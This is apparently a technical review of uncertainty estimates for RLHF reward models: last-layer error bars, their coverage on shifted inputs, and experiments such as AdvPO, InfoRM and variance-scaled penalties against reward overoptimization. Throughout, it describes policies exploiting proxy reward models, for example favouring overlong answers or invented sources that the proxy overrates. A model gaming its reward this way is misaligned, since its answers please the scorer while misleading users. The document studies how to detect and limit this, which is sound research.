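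R2M produces a score without an error bar, so its experiments cannot test coverage, and the comparisons with a retrained head likewise report only win rates. Adding a last-layer error bar to R2M would take a lot of compute, because the policy's hidden states change at every step. Keeping Λ up to date would mean running every stored comparison through both the current policy and the reward model each time.

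## How the error bar behaves far from the training data

As a policy moves away from the training data, the reward model's errors tend to grow, and the error bar has to widen at least as fast for its coverage to hold. The three views differ on whether it will. Algebra can settle part of this question, and experiments on deliberately shifted inputs provide evidence on the rest.

### Prediction and error bar grow at the same rate

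Many networks are built from linear layers and ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones alone. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that when an input x is multiplied by a growing number t, tx eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From then on, the features and scores grow in proportion to t. In a classifier, the probability of one class therefore tends to 1 for almost every x, even though tx looks less and less like the training data. Temperature scaling only delays this, because it divides all the scores by a constant.

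Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, asked what changes if the last layer gets a Gaussian distribution and the backbone stays fixed. For a yes/no classifier with predicted score m and error bar s, averaging over the head weights gives a probability of about

σ( m / √(1 + πs²/8) ).

The prediction m and the error bar s = √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) both double when φ doubles. Far along the ray, their ratio therefore approaches a constant, and the confidence approaches a limit of at most σ(‖ŵ‖ / √(πv/8)), where ŵ is the fitted head and v is the smallest eigenvalue of the head's covariance.

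That limit is below 1 but can be extremely close to it. Suppose Λ = diag(101, 1), as in the earlier examples, and ŵ = (1, 0.5). Far along (0, 1), a direction absent from the training data, the confidence settles at 69%. Far along (1, 0), where all the training inputs lie, it settles at about 99.99999%, even for an input a thousand times longer than any the network has seen. More training data makes v smaller, so the guarantee weakens as the dataset grows.

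Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, found the same problem in practice. When they scaled up images of handwritten digits by a factor t, the confidence of last-layer Laplace stayed far above 10%, the confidence of a uniform guess among ten classes. They attributed this to the network having finitely many features, which makes the variance grow only as t². They fixed it by adding infinitely many ReLU features, spaced ever further from the data, which leave the mean prediction unchanged but make the variance grow as t³. Confidence then falls to that of a uniform guess.

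The extra term also helped at ordinary distances, though unevenly. With the detection threshold set for a 95% true positive rate, the false positive rate fell from 24.8% to 3.9% for a network trained on digits, but only from 29.8% to 29.6% for one trained on CIFAR-10. When Kristiadi and colleagues also used noise images to tune the size of the term, the CIFAR-10 rate fell to 24.2%, but calibration on familiar images got somewhat worse. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gives classifiers an extra class that dominates far from the data, but a reward model has no classes to add it to.

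### How large the pessimism coefficient would have to be

The same growth rates determine what pessimism can do. The pessimistic score of an answer is

ŵᵀφ − k √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ),

and both terms double when φ doubles. Along a direction u the score therefore rises forever if ŵᵀu is larger than k√(uᵀΛ⁻¹u), and falls forever if it is smaller. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, ŵᵀu is at most √(ŵᵀΛŵ) · √(uᵀΛ⁻¹u), with equality when u points along Λŵ. So the pessimistic score stays positive and keeps rising along some direction unless

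k ≥ √(ŵᵀΛŵ).

With Λ = diag(101, 1) and ŵ = (1, 0.5), the threshold is √101.25, or about 10. The worst direction is (101, 0.5), almost exactly the direction of the training data. With k = 2, the score rises without limit along any direction where the first feature is positive and the second is between −0.39 and 0.66 times the first. This much pessimism stops the score from rising along the unfamiliar direction (0, 1) but not along the direction of the training data.

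Writing out Λ shows how the threshold depends on the data:

ŵᵀΛŵ = λ‖ŵ‖² + Σ (ŵᵀφᵢ)².

The sum is of the squared predictions on the training inputs. With 10,000 training answers and predictions of typical size 1, the threshold is at least 100. For a reward model trained on comparisons, the sum uses the predicted gaps between paired answers instead. With 10,000 pairs and a gap of one point, the threshold is at least 44 once the logistic weights are included. Both thresholds are far larger than any multiplier that Zhang and colleagues tried for AdvPO.

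Raising k above the threshold is not a sensible fix. At the threshold, the ellipsoid of radius k around ŵ becomes large enough to contain the zero vector, which gives every answer the same score. The highest pessimistic score is then 0, at φ = 0, regardless of what the reward model has learned.

A score that rises without limit is a mistake only if the true reward does not. Under realizability, a reward that increases along (1, 0) between the training answers keeps increasing beyond them, and the policy should follow it. The rising score is a mistake in cases like the earlier length example, where the true reward peaks at a length of 1 and then drops by one point per unit.

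The cubic variance of Kristiadi and colleagues would eventually stop the policy in that example, because the error bar would grow as t^1.5 and overtake any linear prediction, but this might not happen soon. For example, if k = 2 and the extra variance at length t is 0.01t³ (about equal to the existing variance at length 1), the pessimistic score peaks at a length of about 10.5, where the true reward is −8.5.

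The policy must also be able to reach the open direction. Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem requires inputs of unlimited size, but image pixels lie between 0 and 1. A robot's commands are also bounded, and every answer a language model can write has a feature vector of finite size. The KL penalty provides little protection, since with a small β a lead of two or three points can outweigh the penalty on an answer that the starting policy almost never writes. In practice, reinforcement learning would find such an answer only if the policy could approach it through smaller changes that each raised the score.

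### Normalized features put a ceiling on the error bar

Many language models end with a normalization layer, which rescales the features to roughly the same length before the head uses them. The features then cannot grow along a ray at all, and the concern reverses. Every eigenvalue of Λ is at least λ, so

error bar(x) ≤ ‖φ(x)‖ / √λ.

If every φ has length 1 and λ = 1, the error bar can't exceed 1, however strange the input.

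Normalization protects against runaway scores. With ŵ = (1, 0.5) and features of length 1, no answer can score above 1.12, so the policy has much less to gain from extrapolation. But normalization can also remove information about an answer's length. In the length example, it rescales the features (3, 0) to (1, 0), so the overlong answer gets the same prediction and error bar as an answer of length 1. Its true reward is then 20 error bars from the prediction instead of 13, and the cause is now feature collapse rather than extrapolation. Real networks train with the normalization layer in place, so they can learn to express length through the direction of φ, but whether they do depends on whether the training comparisons required it.

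In a direction that no training input touches, the error bar is exactly ‖φ‖/√λ, so λ alone sets its scale. Familiar data provide little evidence about which λ is right. *CLAPS* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) builds prediction intervals from two variances, one for the noise in the labels and one from last-layer Laplace, and then chooses a multiplier that gives 90% coverage on held-out examples. The paper varied λ from 0.00001 to 100 on eight real datasets. Its intervals were on average 2.1% narrower than intervals without the last-layer term at one extreme of λ, and 0.8% narrower at the other. Over the same range, the error bar in an untouched direction changes by a factor of about 3,000. This is an example of Dawid's worry about convenient priors, since λ hardly affects the intervals on familiar inputs but largely determines the error bar on unfamiliar ones.

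### Gaps between training inputs

A policy can also leave the training data by moving into a gap between training inputs. Suppose the features of a number x are (1, x), and that half of 100 training inputs are at x = −3 and half at x = 3. With λ = 1, Λ is diag(101, 901). The error bar is 0.14 at the training inputs and 0.10 at x = 0, in the middle of the gap. It is narrowest there because the model can only fit straight lines, and data at both ends leave little uncertainty about the line between them.

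A network with many features could bend inside the gap, which would widen its error bar there, but ordinary training doesn't encourage such features. Ober and Rasmussen (2019), in *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression*, trained on noisy values of x³ with nothing between −2 and 2. The neural-linear model's uncertainty estimates were better than an ordinary network's at the edges of the data but seemed worse in the gap. They then removed a middle section from real datasets and tested on it. On two of these, about energy use and naval propulsion, the standard neural-linear model failed catastrophically. Training the features on the marginal likelihood, which accounts for the head's uncertainty, did worse still. A version that also averaged over the unknown noise level avoided the catastrophic failures and, with careful tuning, performed best.

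Thakur, Lorsung and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks*, explain why the error bar can stay narrow in a gap in the training data. It widens there only if different heads on the same features can agree on the training data but disagree in the gap. Features that allow this don't improve the fit to the data, and they tend to need larger backbone weights, which the usual weight penalty discourages. Without the penalty, such features appear only by chance, and in most training runs they didn't appear. Held-out accuracy can't reveal the problem. In one comparison, two models assigned almost the same probability to the test data, although only one of them was uncertain in the gap.

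Their solution trains several extra heads on the same features and encourages them to extrapolate differently. The resulting error bars widened where data were scarce, which supports the view that the backbone has to change. In Bayesian optimization, where a search uses the model's uncertainty to pick the next input to try, the new features performed about as well as existing methods, so the improved error bars did not clearly lead to better choices.

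### Tests on shifted images, text and numbers

Early evidence from larger networks was unfavorable to last-layer methods. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared ways of estimating uncertainty on images with 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths, and on text and advertising data. Every method's calibration got worse as the shift increased, and good calibration on ordinary test data did not predict good calibration on shifted data. Ensembles of ten networks did best on most measures, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Two methods that put uncertainty only on the last layer did worse than an ordinary network on the shifted images. On text, they made more confident mistakes than the ordinary one, especially on documents from an unrelated source.

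Those two methods were cruder than last-layer Laplace. One ignored all correlations between head weights, and the other randomly switched off features. The error bar depends heavily on these correlations, because they reflect which combinations of features the data have tested. Daxberger and colleagues kept them, at least approximately, and got better results in 2021. On distorted CIFAR-10 images, last-layer Laplace was competitive with an ensemble and used a fraction of the computation. On five datasets with natural shifts, such as tissue slides from new hospitals and reviews by new customers, it was much better calibrated than the ordinary network and about as good as an ensemble. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, was also about as good on the classification tasks.

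Their results on completely unfamiliar images suggest why so simple a correction could keep up. The last column is the AUROC for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones, with CIFAR-10 as the training data:

| Method | Average confidence on unfamiliar images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.1% | 0.921 |
| Last-layer Laplace, default | 69.0% | 0.922 |
| Last-layer Laplace, most robust version | 55.7% | 0.924 |
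| Ensemble | 65.4% | 0.940 |

Last-layer Laplace lowered confidence by up to 20 percentage points but hardly improved the ranking. Its gain came mostly from rescaling the uncertainty, which helps calibration but adds little to pessimism with a tuned coefficient.

The 2026 ImageNet comparison by Hofman and colleagues is no more decisive about ranking, and it did not measure the coverage of numerical intervals, the property that matters for a reward model.

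Kim and colleagues did measure it, in a stress test on synthetic data with ten input variables. They trained on 1,000 examples, calibrated 90% intervals on another 2,000, and then froze everything and moved the inputs. Some of the new inputs were far from the training data both in their raw values and in their features. Others had moved in their raw values while their features stayed near the familiar range. The averages over 30 runs were:

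| Test inputs | Typical error | Interval width | Coverage | Coverage without the last-layer term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 0.62 | 2.14 | 89.9% | 89.8% |
| Moved, with distant features | 4.92 | 4.40 | 38.9% | 19.5% |
| Moved, with familiar features | 1.54 | 1.97 | 42.9% | 40.9% |

Kim and colleagues fitted a last layer to features that responded strongly to the shift. The last-layer term worked as its supporters say it should, making the intervals about two and a half times as wide as those without it and doubling the coverage. But the typical error had grown eightfold under the shift while the intervals had only doubled in width, so most of them still missed the truth. This is the clearest measurement of how an error bar can widen as error grows and still lose coverage.

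When the features stayed close to those of the training data, the error grew by a factor of 2.5, but the intervals narrowed slightly because the network's estimate of the label noise fell and the last-layer term added little. Feature collapse should have this effect. Coverage was still no lower than with distant features because the errors were smaller. Feature collapse and extrapolation did comparable damage here, and a backbone that prevented collapse would not have fixed the damage from extrapolation.

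Kim and colleagues used synthetic data and a small network, and they chose the shifted inputs by how far they had moved. A policy would instead choose inputs for their high predictions, which adds a selection effect that this test did not include.

### Uncertainty in every layer

Treating all the weights as uncertain is a natural response to an overconfident Gaussian on the last layer, but it can reduce accuracy on data unlike the training set. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate way of drawing whole networks from the posterior. The average of these networks beat a single trained network by more than five percentage points on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, but on heavily pixelated versions it was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the single network. In another test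 on handwritten digits with added fog or extra brightness, one of the Bayesian networks did no better than guessing, while an ensemble stayed above 90%.

The corners of the digit images illustrate the cause, because they are black in every training example. A black pixel has the value 0, so the weights attached to it never affect the fit, and their posterior is the same as their prior. If noise lights up a corner at test time, each network drawn from the posterior multiplies it by an arbitrary weight and passes the result to the next layer. In a single trained network, the weight penalty has pushed those weights to zero, so the noise has no effect. Izmailov and colleagues show that the same thing happens for any combination of pixels that is constant in the training data. When they added noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least, the Bayesian average performed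 worse and the single network hardly changed. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally.

Ensembles avoid the problem because each member is a trained network whose weights are near zero in directions the training data never vary along. A prior that keeps those weights small also recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the Bayesian average still did worse on images with altered contrast.

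In last-layer methods, uncertainty about the weights largely leaves the average prediction unchanged, because predictions are linear in those weights. Suppose a weight w has a Gaussian posterior with mean 0 and variance 1, and a new input multiplies it by 5. In a linear model, its average contribution to the prediction is 0, and the uncertainty affects only the error bar. If 5w first passes through a ReLU, negative values become 0 and positive values stay the same, so the average is about 2. The prediction rises without any evidence for the increase, and a policy searching for high predictions could exploit such inputs. Izmailov and colleagues note that Bayesian linear regression typically avoids this problem because of its linearity.

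The frozen backbone, however, is a single trained network that has learned to ignore whatever never varied in its training data. This keeps the prediction steady when a new variation is noise, but it can lead to feature collapse when the variation matters, for example when a policy starts inventing sources and no answer in the training data did so. The fully Bayesian network would at least produce a wide spread of predictions for such an answer, because the weights that respond to the new property would still be drawn from the prior.

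## Whether the error bar rises as reinforcement learning exploits a reward model

In the tests on shifted images and synthetic data, researchers chose the unfamiliar inputs. In RLHF the policy produces them, and training pushes it toward the ones that the reward model overrates. The most direct evidence on how a last-layer error bar behaves in this setting comes from Zhang and colleagues' AdvPO experiments. They recorded the error bar while a policy exploited a reward model without restraint.

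### The error bar during overoptimization

They used two public sets of human preferences. Anthropic HH contains about 170,000 conversations with an AI assistant, each with two possible replies and a record of which one a person preferred. TL;DR contains Reddit posts, each with two summaries to compare. For each dataset, they trained a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model on half of the comparisons and used it to relabel the same half. They then flipped 30% of the new labels at random and trained a 7-billion-parameter proxy on the noisy labels. The proxies were 69% accurate on validation comparisons for HH and 76% accurate for TL;DR.

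Zhang and colleagues then trained a policy of the same size as the proxy for 1,500 steps with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. They set the KL penalty to zero to provoke the most severe overoptimization. Every 10 steps, they saved the policy's answers and computed the proxy reward, the gold reward and the error bar.

On both datasets, the proxy reward kept climbing while the gold reward peaked and then fell. The last-layer error bar generally rose over the run and was larger when the gap between proxy and gold reward was larger. An ensemble of three reward models with 3 billion parameters each, roughly the same total size as the single proxy, tracked the gap less well. On TL;DR, the ensemble's spread did not rise steadily with the gap, and using five models instead of three didn't help.

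Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 3-billion-parameter models were too small to capture the preferences well. If so, the comparison is weak evidence about ensembles as a way of estimating uncertainty, because the last-layer error bar was built on a better reward model. They also plotted an ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter models, but claim an advantage only over ensembles of comparable total size.

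They also tried a Gaussian process on the same features. With a linear kernel, this would be the neural-linear model again, but they used a distance-based kernel, so an answer's uncertainty depends on how far its features lie from those of 2,000 randomly chosen training answers. This uncertainty also grew with the gap between proxy and gold reward. On TL;DR, however, it rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, when the two rewards still agreed and the last-layer error bar stayed low. The policy had apparently moved to unfamiliar answers that the proxy could still score correctly.

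Zhang and colleagues preferred the last-layer error bar for this reason. The choice is sensible, but they made it after seeing the gold reward on these runs, so the close match on TL;DR is partly due to selection.

### Why a rising trend is weak evidence

The gap between proxy and gold reward grows over an overoptimized run, so any quantity that drifts upwards during training, such as the KL divergence from the starting policy, will correlate with the gap. The 150 or so saved batches from a run are not independent tests, since each policy is a slightly altered copy of the one before.

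An error bar equal to the step number divided by 1,000 would correlate strongly with the gap, but it would be useless for pessimism because subtracting it would lower the reward of every answer at a given step by the same amount. To steer the policy, an error bar must distinguish between answers that the policy writes at the same stage of training. A better test would check whether, at a single checkpoint, the answers with the widest error bars are the ones the proxy misjudges most.

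The small ensemble did not show this upward trend on TL;DR, and the Gaussian process showed it too early, so the last-layer error bar must have captured something about the policy's answers that they missed. It is still unknown whether the error bar did better than the KL divergence, which also takes little compute.

The gold model is also similar to the proxy, because both started from LLaMA-family language models and learned from the same prompts and answers. If both overrate an answer with invented sources, the gap between their scores stays small even though a careful reader would find the answer harmful. The experiment can therefore reveal only the proxy's errors that the larger gold model doesn't share.

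Zhang and colleagues don't report coverage, and readers can't calculate it from the plots because the error bar has its own axis and its scale depends on the constant b. They chose b from four values to suit training rather than to match a stated probability.

The flipped labels would further complicate a coverage test. If the gold model prefers an answer with probability p, that answer wins in the proxy's training labels with probability 0.3 + 0.4p, which never exceeds 70%. A proxy that fits these labels perfectly would never score one answer more than 0.85 points above another, since σ(0.85) is about 0.70. A gold lead of 2 points would become a proxy lead of 0.63. More data would shrink the error bar but not remove this mismatch in scale, so anyone measuring coverage would have to correct for it first.

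### Outliers in a compressed feature space

A sudden change during training is harder to attribute to the passage of time than a steady rise is. *InfoRM* (2024) describes a warning signal based on such a change, computed in the compressed vectors of its reward model rather than in ordinary last-layer features. The method groups the policy's answers into clusters and finds the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest answer from the fine-tuned starting model. It multiplies each distance by the number of answers in the cluster and adds up the results.

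For example, if 100 answers all lie in clusters 0.5 away from the starting model's answers, the index is 50. If ten of them move to a cluster 8 away, it rises to 125. When a standard reward model guided the policy, the index jumped as outliers appeared in the compressed space. The index stayed much lower throughout when *InfoRM* guided the policy.

The index measures how far outliers lie from the starting model's answers, so it necessarily jumps when they appear. Showing that it detects overoptimization requires separate evidence that the outliers are bad answers. The GPT-4 labels described earlier, from the 2025 follow-up by Miao and colleagues, provide that evidence.

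*InfoRM* also reports that the index is unsuitable for reward models without the compression step, because outliers in their features correspond only weakly to overoptimized answers. This is hard to reconcile with the AdvPO result that an error bar on ordinary features rose with the gap. Both findings can be true if ordinary features can be used to detect that the policy as a whole has drifted, but not to identify which answers are bad. Detecting overall drift would be enough to produce the AdvPO plots, but penalizing individual answers would require identifying the bad ones.

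Neither version of the method yields an interval for the reward, so there was no coverage to check. A distance of 8 in feature space can't be converted into points of reward until someone measures how large the errors are at that distance.

### Whether the penalty produced better answers

A penalty based on an imperfect error bar can still improve the policy. In the synthetic test, AdvPO kept the gold reward high and the policy close to its starting point, and the error bar on the policy's answers stayed stable. It stayed stable partly because stable uncertainty was one of the criteria for choosing b.

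The more demanding test used real human preferences, with no gold model. Zhang and colleagues trained policies with a KL coefficient of 0.05 and compared the policies' answers on 200 prompts from HH and 100 from TL;DR. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped. If its two verdicts disagreed or it declared a tie, three people voted. In the table, "per-answer penalty" means PPO with each answer's reward reduced according to that answer's last-layer uncertainty.

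| Comparison | HH: win / tie / lose (%) | TL;DR: win / tie / lose (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPO against PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference answers | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5 / 33 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |
| AdvPO against per-answer penalty | 36 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| AdvPO against three-model ensemble | 43 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |
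| Per-answer penalty against PPO | 33.5 / 39.5 / 27 | 50 / 20 / 30 |

AdvPO won more often than it lost in every comparison, but much of its lead on TL;DR came from the reference answers. Its margin of wins over losses was 57 percentage points against plain PPO and 16 against PPO with the same references. If margins were additive, the references would account for about 41 of the 57 points. AdvPO also beat its version without references by 57 points, the same as its margin over plain PPO, which suggests that its form of pessimism contributed little on TL;DR without them. On HH, where the reference answers varied in quality, giving them to PPO reduced AdvPO's margin only from 11 points to 10.

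The references helped PPO, which is somewhat surprising because plain PPO has no adversary, so subtracting the reward of a fixed reference answer doesn't change which policy is best. It changes only the baseline PPO compares each new answer with, which can make the updates steadier. Part of AdvPO's advantage on TL;DR may therefore have nothing to do with uncertainty.

AdvPO won 71 comparisons and lost 50 against PPO with references on HH, and won 55 and lost 39 on TL;DR. Either split alone could easily be due to chance, but equally good policies would produce a combined split this uneven less than 2% of the time. AdvPO probably provides a benefit beyond that of the references, though the size of that benefit is uncertain.

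Zhang and colleagues also chose the final models in a way that may have favoured AdvPO. For PPO, they kept the checkpoint with the highest validation reward. Without a gold model, that reward comes from the proxy, so this rule tends to select a checkpoint that has exploited the proxy heavily. For AdvPO, they required a high validation reward without a continuous rise in uncertainty. Applying the AdvPO rule to the PPO runs would have shown how much of the gain came from using the error bar to stop training early and how much came from using it as a penalty.

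AdvPO's penalty on an answer isn't the answer's own error bar. With g as the average change in features relative to the references, solving for the adversary's choice gives a penalty of

b · φᵀM⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g).

AdvPO's adjustment to the reward is large for answers whose features lie in the poorly covered direction in which the policy as a whole has moved. In the earlier example with M = diag(201, 3) and b = 2, suppose the policy has moved by g = (0, 1). An answer with features (1, 1) loses 1.15 points and one with features (1, −1) gains 1.15, although both have an error bar of 0.58. A good result for AdvPO is therefore evidence more about this direction than about the error bars of individual answers.

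Comparing the per-answer penalty with PPO tests those error bars more directly, since neither method used references. The penalty beat PPO by 6.5 points on HH and 20 on TL;DR. These gains are modest, but equally good policies would produce a combined split this uneven only about 2% of the time.

The results give mixed support to the argument that AdvPO does better because it is less conservative. On TL;DR, AdvPO beat the per-answer penalty by 37 points and its own version without references by 57, which suggests that the per-answer penalty was better than AdvPO without references. The HH results suggest the opposite. Zhang and colleagues did not compare these two methods directly.

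### Twenty heads on one backbone

Another way to estimate the last layer's uncertainty is to train several heads on one backbone and measure how much their scores differ. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan put 20 linear heads on a language model with about 1 billion parameters. They trained the heads and the backbone together on about 9,200 human comparisons from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions with pairs of answers, then kept both fixed while PPO trained the policy. In each run, one head supplied the reward and the other 19 supplied the variance, so the variance was not computed from the reward it was meant to correct.

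On held-out comparisons, the heads identified the preferred answer only 58.6% of the time on average, and their average loss was 0.680, compared with 0.693 for guessing. This inaccuracy makes the setting a hard test for plain PPO and favours any method that learns to discount noise.

Instead of subtracting a penalty, Banerjee and colleagues divide by the variance. Each answer's training signal is

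(r − c) / σ²,

where c is an average reward for the batch that gives more weight to answers with low variance. Suppose that c = 0, answer A has a reward of 2 and a variance of 4, and answer B has a reward of 1 and a variance of 0.5. Dividing gives A a signal of 0.5 and B a signal of 2, so training favours B. Subtracting a tenth of the variance leaves A at 1.6 and B at 0.95, so A still comes out ahead. Dividing also weakens the signal against an answer that looks bad but is uncertain, whereas subtraction makes it look worse.

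They trained Pythia policies with 1.4 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 policies with 7 billion, with different heads and KL targets, and measured how often a policy ended up no better than its starting point according to a gold model, a separate reward model from AlpacaFarm. The table shows this risk at the last checkpoint within each limit on KL divergence.

| Policy and method | KL up to 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
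|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, plain PPO | 15.5% | 16.2% | 20.2% | 26.7% | 37.8% |
| Pythia, subtracting 0.1σ² | 15.7% | 16.3% | 20.3% | 26.3% | 37.2% |
| Pythia, dividing by σ² | 14.8% | 16.3% | 18.7% | 21.5% | 24.7% |
| Qwen, plain PPO | 27.7% | 36.3% | 47.2% | 55.3% | 64.3% |
| Qwen, subtracting 0.1σ² | 26.7% | 33.8% | 46.2% | 53.5% | 62.3% |
| Qwen, dividing by σ² | 7.0% | 5.5% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 4.7% |

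The risk of plain PPO grew as the policy drifted further, as expected from overoptimization. Subtracting a penalty hardly changed the risk. Dividing by the variance reduced it greatly for Qwen and, at larger divergences, moderately for Pythia. Taken at face value, this is the strongest evidence that disagreement between last layers can protect a policy.

The Qwen figures need some caution. The paper's text says each percentage is based on about 20 Qwen policies, but a table lists 60 to 69, and 36.3% is not a whole number of policies out of either 20 or the 62 listed for that column. Banerjee and colleagues also repeated the experiment with fewer heads. With five, the risk when dividing by the variance rose to between 14.2% and 21.5%, as expected from a noisier variance. But the risk of plain PPO, which does not use the variance, also rose, to between 48.2% and 74.0%, so something other than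 the variance estimate must have differed between these experiments.

Even if the gain is real, it doesn't show that the variances are the right size. After dividing, Banerjee and colleagues rescale the signals in each batch to their original overall magnitude, so training would be identical if every variance were 100 times too small. The method therefore needs only the ratios between variances to be informative. The paper also does not check intervals against the gold reward on the trained policies' answers.

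Simulations in the same paper also show the reverse, that correct variances can fail to help. In bandit problems with 50 to 1,000 actions and known Gaussian errors, small policy updates left the policy worse off 16% to 19% of the time. Dividing by the true variance reduced this to between 5% and 7%, but subtracting the full variance raised it to between 20% and 33%. Subtraction pushes the policy towards actions with precisely known rewards, whether high or low. The updates are deliberately small, so the policy has little chance to exploit extreme overestimates, where subtraction should help most.

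In another simulation, dividing reduced the risk from 3.4% to 2.3% when the variances were estimated from five models, but raised it to 5.2% when they were estimated from three. Three ensemble members may be too few, which is another reason not to conclude much from the weak results of the three-model ensembles in the AdvPO comparisons.

With real reward models the benefit was smaller. Banerjee and colleagues generated 16 answers to each of 512 prompts and calculated the best small update exactly, without training a language model. When all the answers started out equally likely, dividing by the variance lowered the risk from 29.2% to 23.5%, and subtracting a tenth of the variance gave a risk of 31.0%. They attribute the smaller benefit to variances that differ less between real answers than in the simulations. Less accurate variances would also reduce the benefit. The dynamics of PPO probably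 also contributed to the much larger gain in the Qwen runs.

A related measurement casts doubt on what the variance represents. Ten heads on a frozen Gemma model with 2 billion parameters disagreed mostly about the general level of the scores, which has no effect on a comparison between two answers. With scores on a scale from 1 to 20, the median variance of the score for a single preferred answer was between 3.8 and 5.1 on four sets of comparisons. The median variance of the difference between the preferred and rejected answers' scores was only 1.38 on ordinary chat and 0.01 on reasoning problems.

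This repeats the politeness example with real data. In directions where paired answers never differ, the heads largely keep their initial random weights, so their scores still differ. If the 20 heads in the PPO runs behaved similarly, much of σ² came from disagreement that the comparisons could not have removed.

### Scaling the KL penalty by the variance

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, multiply the KL penalty on each answer by the variance of that answer's reward across reward models. The penalty therefore restricts the policy little when the reward models give an answer similar scores, and more when their scores differ. They trained 80 policies with this method and 80 with ordinary PPO, using GPT-2 as the policy and ten reward models based on Gemma. They used a separate reward model with 8 billion parameters as the gold model.

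Only 5% of the variance-aware policies scored below the starting policy, compared with 29% of the ordinary ones. The two groups had similar average gold rewards, 0.34 and 0.31, but rewards varied much less among the variance-aware policies. Training so many policies makes this result more reliable than a comparison of single runs.

However, a stronger KL penalty could explain part of this result. The ordinary runs used a coefficient of 1, and the variance-aware runs used σ². If the variances averaged between 4 and 6, as they did for the ten Gemma heads in the other paper, the penalty was several times larger in the variance-aware runs, which alone would keep those policies closer together. A third group of policies, trained with the average variance as a constant coefficient, would have separated the effect of a larger penalty from the effect of varying it with the variance.

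Banerjee and colleagues also ran six comparisons in which a large language model gave each text a range of scores. The risk fell in all six, in the best case from 36% to 7%. But they defined the true reward as the midpoint of the range and drew the noisy reward from inside it. The intervals therefore contained the true reward by construction, including for the trained policy's answers. These runs show that a policy can benefit from correct intervals, but they don't test whether a reward model can provide them.

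### Learned variances and conformal intervals

A reward model can also learn to predict its own uncertainty. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* has two heads, which predict the mean μ and standard deviation σ of an answer's reward. Training averages the Bradley-Terry probability over both answers' reward distributions. This tends to lower σ when the model predicts a preference correctly and raise it when the prediction is wrong.

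The penalty in reinforcement learning is not σ itself. For each new answer, the method computes how much its reward distribution overlaps with those of other answers sampled during training, and treats a large average overlap as high uncertainty. For two answers the overlap is

√(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²))).

In a test of a 3-billion-parameter policy on HH prompts, GPT-4o-mini compared the policy's answers with GPT-4o's. The policy's win rate was 14.6% before training. With a standard reward model, it peaked at 49.1% after 640 steps and then declined. With the overlap penalty, it peaked at 54.7% after 960 steps. With an ensemble of five reward models, it reached 47.8% using a variance penalty and 50.3% using the lowest score in the ensemble. The figure for each method is its best result on the test prompts over a whole run, so all of them are somewhat optimistic.

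The penalty delayed the decline, but it doesn't behave like an error bar, because an answer can count as certain just by getting an extreme score. Suppose that every answer has σ = 1 and that most earlier answers have a predicted reward near 0. A new answer with a predicted reward of 0 overlaps with them completely, so its uncertainty is 1. An answer with a predicted reward of 4 has an overlap of only 0.14, so it counts as fairly certain even if its predicted reward is far too high. At the penalty weight of 10 used in the experiment, the first answer loses 10 points and the second loses 1.4, so the second answer's lead grows from 4 points to 12.6.

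Using σ directly as the penalty produced a worse policy, even though σ is closer to the usual meaning of an error bar. The paper's other tests of uncertainty used fixed data. As more training preferences were reversed, the measured uncertainty rose until half were reversed, then fell as the reversed preference became the consistent one. It was also higher on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary chat. The paper does not compare the uncertainty with the size of the reward error on the trained policy's answers, or report how often the interval around μ contained a gold reward.

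*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to predict several quantiles of the reward, then uses conformal calibration on held-out ratings to set the width of an interval meant to cover 90% of ratings. The intervals are designed for GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that generates several answers to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

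This standardization can magnify a single error. In their example, a useful answer scores 8, and a wordy one that ignores the instruction to be brief scores 20. The group average is 9, so GRPO gives the useful answer a signal of −0.15 and the wordy one +1.66. Pan and colleagues reduce the signal of any answer with a wide interval. This would protect the policy as long as the interval around the spurious 20 is wide.

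The paper reports no reinforcement learning results, although its summary says that the method reduces reward hacking. On three datasets, it measures how well the model predicts ratings for the half of the test answers with the lowest estimated uncertainty. The predictions explained 54%, 79% and 99% of the variation, compared with 53%, 77% and 96% for the best competing methods. This shows that the intervals rank errors well on ordinary test answers, but the results table does not report coverage even for those answers.

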